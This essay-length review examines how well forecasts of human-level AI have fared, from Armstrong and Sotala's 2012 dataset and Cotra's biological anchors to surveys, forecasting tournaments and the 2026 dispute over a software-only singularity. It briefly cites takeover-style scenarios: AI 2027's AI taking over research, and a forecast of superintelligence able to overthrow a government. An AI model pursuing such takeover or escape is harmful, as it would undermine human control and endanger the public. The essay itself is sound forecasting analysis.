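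Other critics questioned Centaur's predictions. Hanbo Xie and Jian-Qiao Zhu deleted the task descriptions and found that Centaur still did better than specialised models on some tasks. It may have relied on habits in people's earlier choices, since someone who has pressed the left key ten times will probably press it again. Sabrina Namazova and colleagues ran Centaur through experiments without a real person's choices to follow, and its behaviour differed systematically from people's.

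Binz's group did show one way to get from prediction to theory. In one experiment, people used ratings from several experts to choose between two products. A language model read the data and proposed a simple strategy that people might be using. The researchers looked at choices that Centaur had predicted correctly and the strategy had not, and saw that people sometimes trusted the best expert over a majority. They revised the strategy into a short rule that predicted choices about as well as Centaur, whose accuracy they had used to estimate how much of the behavior could be explained. This method is useful, but it produced a theory of one small task, and Newell had complained that psychologists already had too many theories of that kind.

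Kevin Kelly (2026), the founding executive editor of *Wired*, is more hopeful in *Without a theory of intelligence*. He compares AI to the microscope, which led to the germ theory of disease. He points out that researchers can open an artificial mind, disturb it and run it again, which they can't do with a person. He expects to learn more about the brain by building a thousand AIs under a real theory of intelligence than neuroscientists have learned in a century.

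Kelly's history understates how long a theory can take to follow the instrument that makes it possible. Antonie van Leeuwenhoek saw bacteria through a microscope in the 1670s, but Louis Pasteur and Robert Koch did not establish the germ theory until about two hundred years later. Researchers who study artificial minds also risk learning only about artificial minds, as Centaur's memory for digits suggests.

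He also claims that without a theory of intelligence people can never predict what AI will do. This is too strong, since engineers predicted GPT-4's loss without one. His better argument is that a theory might show whether today's language models get 1 percent or 90 percent of what is physically possible from their processors. Better methods could give a hundredfold gain in the first case, equal to almost three years of growth in compute at a factor of five a year, but almost nothing in the second. Nobody knows which figure is right, so forecasters can't tell how much progress better methods could bring.

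### One theory or several

Kelly concedes that there may be no general theory of intelligence to find. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, trace many disputes about AI to this question. Realists, in their terms, think intelligence is a single capacity that scientists can discover and use to rank people, animals and machines. Legg and Hutter's formula, which gives every agent a single score, is an example of the realist view. Pluralists think there are many separate capacities, each of which makes sense only in its own setting, with no common scale. Oldenburg and colleagues don't take a side, and they stress that most researchers are somewhere in between.

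One of their examples is the desert ant, which finds its way home across featureless ground by keeping track of how far it has gone and in which directions. This method would work very badly in a forest, where obstacles get in the way and landmarks are everywhere. A realist would reply that ants and people solve the same problem, planning a path under uncertainty, by different means. Pluralists answer that the common problem exists only in the mind of the person comparing them.

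Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge that if pluralism counts every way of coping with an environment as intelligence, then every surviving species is intelligent and the word explains nothing. In *What is intelligence?*, John Vastola (2025) takes a middle position and treats intelligence as a matter of degree. He borrows a comparison from the physicist Max Tegmark, who imagined a single "athletic quotient" that would decide every Olympic event. Such a quotient would be absurd, because the best weightlifter is a poor gymnast, yet some people clearly are more athletic than others. Vastola also reports an argument by the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein that the Wright brothers could improve their aeroplanes without defining flight. That is true, but they could also measure distance and time in the air, which everyone agreed mattered.

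When a larger model does better on many tests at once, realists see progress toward general intelligence, while pluralists see a series of separate improvements. The Epoch Capabilities Index gives realists some support, because its single number for each model predicts scores on dozens of benchmarks fairly well. But the laboratories train every model on nearly everything, so separate abilities might rise together only because the same companies pay to improve them all. Uneven performance across tasks fits pluralism better, although realists can attribute it to gaps in training that engineers will fill.

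For a realist, it makes sense to ask when AI will reach the human level, and a theory of intelligence could in principle help answer that question. If the pluralists are right, no theory could give a single date for human-level AI, and forecasters would have to list the abilities they mean and predict each one separately.

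## 2012–2026: forecasts of human-level AI put to the test

Most people who forecast human-level AI have named a single date, whatever they thought intelligence was. By 2012, researchers at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with advanced AI, had searched literature published since 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of them with dates. Armstrong and Sotala reduced each of the 95 to one year, usually the midpoint of a range, and looked for patterns.

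The most common prediction was that human-level AI was 15 to 25 years away. Recent forecasters favoured the same distance as earlier ones whose predicted dates had already passed. That distance is convenient for forecasters because it is near enough to make their work sound important but too far off to be checked during their careers. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for another popular theory, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 gave a date within five years of it.

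The predictions were expected to be poor, because forecasters of human-level AI never learn whether they were right. Forecasters could still have split the problem into parts or tested themselves by predicting nearer events, but a surprising number just reported their intuition.

Armstrong and Sotala also mistakenly reported that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. In 2016 AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasting, noticed that the published data did not record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column that recorded how each person arrived at a date. The entry "expert authority" in that column covered experts who gave no argument and non-experts who relied on experts. As a result, Ray Kurzweil and Rodney Brooks appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala agreed there had been an error, and Armstrong re-sorted the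 predictions by who had made them.

| Who made the prediction | 10 to 25 years away | More than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups differ, but that may not be because one knows more. People who expect human-level AI soon are more likely to choose to work on it.

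### How a missing theory changes a date

Many of the 95 predictions gave the year when computers would reach some level of computing power, often the brain's. Suppose that training a human-level AI takes 10^*R* operations, that the largest training run so far took 10^*A*, and that the amount available grows by *g* orders of magnitude a year. The wait in years is then

*T* = (*R* − *A*) / *g*.

Forecasters can measure *A* and *g*, but they need a theory to know *R*. If their estimate of *R* is wrong by *k* orders of magnitude, the date moves by

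*k* / *g* years.

The growth rate should include better algorithms as well as more hardware, since halving the compute a task needs has the same effect as doubling the compute available. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives figures that the analyst John Crox took from Epoch AI in 2025, based partly on companies' plans. Compute for the largest training runs grows 3.6-fold a year, and better algorithms make each operation 3 times as effective each year. Effective compute therefore grows about 10.7-fold a year, so *g* is about 1.03 and each order of magnitude takes about a year.

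| Growth per year | Requirement wrong by a factor of 10 | Wrong by a factor of 1,000 | Wrong by a factor of a trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold (doubling every two years) | 7 years | 20 years | 80 years |
| 3.6-fold | 2 years | 5 years | 22 years |
| 10.7-fold | 1 year | 3 years | 12 years |

At the current growth rate, *g*, a forecaster can be badly wrong about what intelligence requires and still be nearly right about the date. Errors in *g* matter more for distant forecasts. If *g* is twice what the forecaster assumed, the wait is half as long, so a two-year forecast is off by one year and a forty-year forecast by twenty.

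### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made the most careful forecast of this kind in 2020. She wanted to know when "transformative AI" would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* describes her method, which in outline was as follows:

1. Estimate how much computation the human brain does.
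2. Estimate how much compute it would take, with the methods of 2020, to train a neural network that does as much. Nobody knew, so Cotra used several "anchors". One was the computation done by all animals' brains during evolution. Others assumed that the network must learn tasks lasting seconds, weeks or years. She combined them in a weighted average.
3. Estimate how fast better algorithms will reduce that requirement.
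4. Estimate how fast compute will get cheaper and how much companies will spend on it, and find the year in which somebody can afford the training run.

Cotra's estimate was about 2050. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute, thought the whole method was wrong. He distrusted the anchors and expected some new paradigm to make the calculation irrelevant, just as calculations about the machines of 1900 could not have predicted what an aeroplane could do in 1920. He concluded that AI would come sooner than Cotra estimated, because if existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, people would probably find better ones first.

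Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, returned to the dispute in 2026. By then most forecasts ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and Alexander concluded that Cotra's date was about twenty years too late. But no new paradigm had overturned her model. Effective compute had continued to drive progress, as she assumed, and she had predicted spending and prices fairly well. She was wrong mainly about algorithms, which she expected to improve by about 30 percent a year, while Epoch AI estimates 200 percent.

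Cotra's main source on algorithmic progress was a study which found that the compute needed to reach a fixed score at classifying photographs had fallen 44-fold in seven years, an efficiency gain of about 70 percent a year. She assumed slower progress for a transformative model, because researchers can't directly optimise a model that nobody has trained. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks, where easy gains are still available, than on easy tasks like this one. Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of her forecasting model.

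In all, Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, while Epoch AI's estimates imply 10.7-fold. Algorithms account for about three-quarters of that difference on a logarithmic scale. If the requirement was twelve orders of magnitude away in 2020, reaching it would take 22 years at her rate and 12 at Epoch AI's. This calculation only approximates her full model, which also limited how much anyone would spend. In 2023, Tom Davidson extended the model to allow for AI speeding up its own development, which gave a median forecast of 2043. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's version, the median fell to 2030.

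The anchors, by contrast, hardly affected the forecast, because the very high and very low ones roughly cancelled out. According to Alexander, a model that keeps only the brain anchor, with tasks lasting hours to days, gives nearly the same date. So Cotra's lack of a theory of intelligence seems to have hurt her forecast less than one badly estimated trend did.

Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, ran a similar test using forecasts from a 2022 tournament. She put some of the forecasts about trends into Cotra's model and kept Cotra's estimate of the compute required. These changes alone lowered the chance of having enough compute by 2050 from 46 percent to about 20 percent and delayed the median date by about thirty years, to around 2080.

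Alexander's verdict has a weakness: he compares Cotra's forecast with newer forecasts rather than with an outcome, because transformative AI has not arrived. If the compute requirement turns out to be ten orders of magnitude higher than she thought, 2050 could still prove a much better forecast than 2030. A theory of learning might also have helped forecast the trend itself by giving some idea of how much algorithms could improve.

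In the comments on the Astral Codex Ten post, one commenter suggested that social pressure had more or less fixed Cotra's answer in advance, and that if she had used a higher figure for algorithms, she would have adjusted something else until the date sounded reasonable. Alexander replied that she had used the only suitable study available. The commenter pointed out that in 2022, when Cotra moved her date to 2040, she gave about five reasons, none of which was simply faster algorithms. Her revision shows that the model could be adjusted, but not that anyone adjusted it to please people.

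Cotra's range is harder to defend than her central date. Her model gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as those in typical forecasts today. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, explained that the model used single values for quantities such as the rate of algorithmic progress, when it should have used ranges that could change over time.

### What researchers said when asked

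Surveys avoid this modelling by asking people who build AI for their own dates. In 2016, Katja Grace asked 352 of them when AI would reach 32 milestones. Alexander checked the answers about seven years later in *Through a Glass Darkly*. The median forecast was too early for six milestones and too late for six others, and the misses were small, so Alexander saw no consistent bias towards optimism or pessimism. The researchers had even predicted that AI would write a good high-school history essay in 2023.

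Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, with the same questions and mostly different researchers. This time nine milestones arrived earlier than the median answer and none arrived later. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10 percent chance of arriving so soon. Some had been reached before the survey, such as beating top poker players, which an AI did in 2019 but the median researcher in 2022 expected in 2027. ChatGPT reached five more about three months after the survey, though the researchers had expected them to take four to ten years.

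Alexander suspects that people answer such questions by choosing a number of years that sounds right. A task that seems hard but not impossible gets about six years, whether the question comes in 2016 or 2022. Between those years, the median predicted date moved by three years. It should have moved by six if researchers were only choosing a number that sounded right, and stayed about the same if they had reasons for a particular date and learned nothing new.

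The wording of the question also shifted forecasts by decades. In 2016 the median date was 2061 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2138 for machines that can do every occupation better and more cheaply. The gap was nearly the same size in the 2023 survey. Someone with even a rough theory of what human-level AI requires would have noticed that the two questions are almost the same. The answers are therefore better evidence that researchers lacked such a theory than of when human-level AI will arrive.

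### Forecasts that have come due

The 2022 tournament brought together 80 superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, and 89 experts on threats to humanity. They worked in teams for four months and won prizes for good arguments. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores their forecasts on the 38 questions with known answers. Four of these questions concerned what AI could do, and the table gives the average probability each group gave the actual result.

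| What happened | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score reached on MMLU, the exam in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, though the experts did better. Both also overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. But the four AI questions are closely related. A forecaster who underestimated language models in 2022 would probably get all four wrong, so they provide little more evidence than one question would.

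One-year forecasts have been more accurate. Around the beginning of 2025, 421 people predicted where AI would stand at the end of the year. Most of them were fairly new to AI and expected human-level machines by 2040. Epoch AI compared their median answers with the results.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is a human expert's score) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
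| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Forecasters did well on most of the benchmarks but badly on revenue and public opinion. The revenue question used an out-of-date starting figure, but that explains only part of the error. Many assumed that revenue would double or triple, and it grew almost fivefold.

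Forecasts for the following year were much less accurate. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions for the eighteen months to October 2026, including his own. In August 2025 he expected the best FrontierMath score to be 32 percent at the end of 2026, which was more than most people expected. Models had already reached 40 percent by the end of 2025, and 94 percent by September 2026. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion at the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July.

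The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. In December 2024, more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to one of those problems, Navier–Stokes. The forecasts in Grace's surveys were similarly far off. Researchers expected AI to prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals in 2066 when asked in 2016, and in 2037 when asked in 2022. Todd had given a 7 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium-type problem by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who had predicted such progress. Gary Marcus called his July 2025 prediction "pure fantasy".

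Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. Benchmark progress had sped up in 2024, and he did not know whether to trust the new trend or the old one, so he often guessed halfway between them. He also treated a rise from 2 to 4 percent as a small step, when on a steady curve it can represent as much progress as a later rise from 10 to 20 percent. Both are mistakes about extending a curve, and correcting them did not require a theory of intelligence. Todd says his forecasts improved once he corrected them.

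He also found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, that AI experts did better, and that the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Company heads have a motive to promise a lot, but their forecasts were among the best, which is awkward for sceptics. Most of these errors have one cause, the faster trend since 2024, so they are better evidence about that period than about whether forecasters will be too cautious in the next.

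### Forecasts that ran too fast

Many optimistic forecasts have also failed, including Hinton's 2016 prediction about radiologists and predictions about driverless cars. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the next year. Tesla's robotaxis began carrying passengers in June 2025, with a small number of cars in one city and an employee in each.

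Rodney Brooks, who thinks people routinely underestimate how long deployment takes, published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has graded it every year since. He predicted that no driverless taxi service would start in a major American city before 2021, even with limits on where and when it ran. Paying passengers could use one in the suburbs of Phoenix in late 2020 and in San Francisco in 2022, so Brooks was far closer than Musk. He also expected a "next big thing" beyond deep learning to emerge between 2023 and 2027, and later counted language models as fulfilling that prediction. That grade is generous, since language models are deep learning, and it shows that even a dated prediction can be hard to grade without an agreed account of which methods are alike.

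Musk and Hinton each started from an ability that machines were in fact acquiring and predicted how quickly it would replace people. A car that can handle 99 percent of trips is good enough for a demonstration but not for a taxi service. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, makes a related argument about AI in general, that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. Nearly everyone underestimated how much customers would pay for AI, however, so forecasting errors don't fit a simple pattern of overestimating use and underestimating ability.

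*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025), the best-known fast forecast of recent years, is a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. The writers considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median dates were later. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent. Scores on SWE-bench Verified were well below the prediction, while OpenAI's revenue was slightly above it, at $20 billion a year against $18 billion. The scenario was too fast, but it was much closer than a survey that misses by decades.

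Todd and most other forecasters expected AI to have little effect on economic output or employment by now, and Todd judges that they were right. Their success is weak evidence about later years, because people who expect explosive change and people who expect slow change both predicted little effect at first.

### Trends, models and judgement compared

Over a year or two, extending a trend has been the hardest method to beat. Individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament did worse than a formula that continued the current trend. The median of all their forecasts was much more accurate, but it still did not clearly beat the formula. However, this result covers all 38 questions, many of which concerned things that change slowly or rare events that did not happen. For AI alone, extending a trend from before 2024 would also have underestimated progress.

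Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that trends are useful only for tasks AI can already do to some extent, because if every model scores zero there is no trend to extend. Erdil gives three examples of people being misled by what AI could do at the time. In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson asked AI experts how far their fields had come towards human ability in twenty years. Extending their answers put human-level AI a century or more away. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne reasoned that computers would do well where a programmer could specify the problem, just as deep learning was removing the need to specify it. Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could do did not mention programming, mathematics or answering questions.

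Daron Acemoglu's more recent estimate of the economic effects of AI starts from the 20 percent of work that language models could affect. Companies would find it worthwhile to automate 23 percent of that, or 4.6 percent of all work. If the cost of that work falls by about 15 percent, output rises by less than 1 percent over ten years. Erdil accepts this estimate for somewhat better versions of 2024's models, but he objects that in ten years AI will do many things those models could not do at all.

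For such tasks Erdil prefers to start from the brain, which proves that they are possible. His calculation runs as follows:

1. The brain does roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a person of 30 has lived for about 10⁹ seconds. So 10²⁴ operations are enough to train a human-level mind, if one has the right learning algorithm. AI companies passed that amount in about 2023.
2. What they lack is the algorithm. Evolution found one, and it can't have used more than about 10⁴⁵ operations.
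3. People have so far used somewhere between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ operations in their own search. Suppose the amount they need is equally likely to be at any order of magnitude between there and 10⁴⁵.
4. Total compute should grow about a thousandfold by 2030, which is three orders of magnitude. Starting from 10³⁰, that covers 3 of the remaining 15, or 20 percent.

Erdil halved this to 10 percent to allow for errors in the model, then said the true chance was probably well above that, because engineers can make up for a worse algorithm with more compute. The calculation is a good way to think about a task with no track record. But the number comes mostly from step 3, where Erdil had no information and sensibly spread the probability evenly, which expresses ignorance without reducing it.

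Long-range forecasts from first principles have had mixed results. In 1999 Kurzweil combined an estimate of the brain's computing power with Moore's law and predicted human-level AI in 2029, a date that is still possible. Legg's similar forecast has also held up fairly well. Cotra applied a more careful version of the same approach to twenty more years of evidence and got 2050. At most one of these dates can be right, and the simpler calculations may turn out to be more accurate only because their errors cancelled.

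Nobody yet knows which forecasting method is best over ten years or more. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked to old forecasts for an answer but learned little from them. Many were too vague to score, such as a 1964 prediction of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Few forecasters had said how confident they were, and he could rarely compare their accuracy with that of a simple rule. Most of the forecasts in the best-known research on superforecasters covered one to six months.

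Accuracy on short-range forecasts doesn't show which long-range forecasts to trust either. In the 2022 tournament, the most accurate forecasters of near-term events did not share a particular view about long-term risks. In Epoch AI's survey, people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate.

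Overconfidence is the one fault that appears in forecasts over every time span and on every side of the debate. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, asked readers questions about AI in 2027 and 2030, and had them give ranges they were 90 percent sure contained the answer (Carlini 2025). On one question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and so far apart that no possible result could fall inside more than half of them. He found overconfidence both among people who expected mass unemployment and among people who thought AI was a fad.

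### 2027 or 2040

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, returned to roughly the forecast in that scenario. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. The term means AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

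A report from METR did the most to change the forecasters' minds. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as AI had in the past, and that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the increase. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3. The forecasters concluded that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as in the past. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at less than 4 percent. When they kept only the model's runs that matched METR's estimate, the median date was February 2027. Several simpler methods, which mostly extended recent trends, gave dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028.

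Their dates have moved often. *AI 2027* gave 2027 as the most likely year. At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median for AI that can replace a company's programmers was late 2029, and AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved it to mid-2028. Forecasters should change their minds when they learn something, and this group publishes its changes and mistakes. But its forecast depends so much on one uncertain estimate that it could easily move again.

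The group used to use METR's time horizons to estimate when AI could replace programmers, but it lacked a theory of what time horizon that would take. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows the required horizon, or even whether any finite one would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate from measurements of how much AI speeds up programmers. These measurements are closer to the ability they care about, but they still have to guess how large a speed-up amounts to replacement.

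Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, expects full automation much later, with a median of 2040. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, brought him together with Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects superintelligence in 2027. Their views are closer than the gap between those dates makes them look. Erdil gives about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gives more than 50 percent. A modest difference in probability can move a median by many years if the rest of the probability is spread over decades. The two dates are also for different things, since full automation covers more than research.

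Erdil says he and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about what he calls the software-only singularity. In this scenario, a company with fixed computing hardware and no new outside data uses its AI to do research that produces better AI, which then does better research. Kokotajlo thinks this loop will probably run a long way, but Erdil doubts that the evidence is strong enough to expect it.

A simple model shows how much depends on this. In it, each doubling in the efficiency of AI software makes research *f* times as fast, but also makes the next doubling *b* times as much work, because the easy ideas have been used up. Each doubling therefore takes *b*/*f* times as long as the one before, and the first takes six months.

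| *b*/*f* | The next three doublings | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4.8, 3.8 and 3.1 months | just over 2 years |
| 1.0 | 6, 6 and 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 7.2, 8.6 and 10.4 months | 13 years |

Ratios of 0.8 and 1.2 are hard to tell apart after one or two doublings, but the choice between them accounts for almost all of the difference between a forecast of 2028 and one of 2040. The ratio may also change over time, for instance if researchers run short of hardware for experiments.

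A theory of intelligence would settle only part of this. A good theory of learning might show how much more efficient software can get, and so how many doublings remain before the loop has to stop. It might also show whether AI can find better algorithms by thinking or has to run large experiments, which would help estimate *f*. But *b* depends on how hard the remaining ideas are to find, which no theory is likely to predict. Forecasters would also still have to guess whether companies will slow down, as the AI Futures Project wants them to.

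Other forecasts from the same month fall between these two or close to one of them. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on OpenAI's board, gave a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, according to Patel (2026, *Paul Christiano*). Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030 and defended that date in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026).

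Erdil also made testable predictions for 2027. He expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store, and AI that can control a robot well enough to fold laundry at about human speed. The researchers Grace surveyed in 2016 expected machines to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021.
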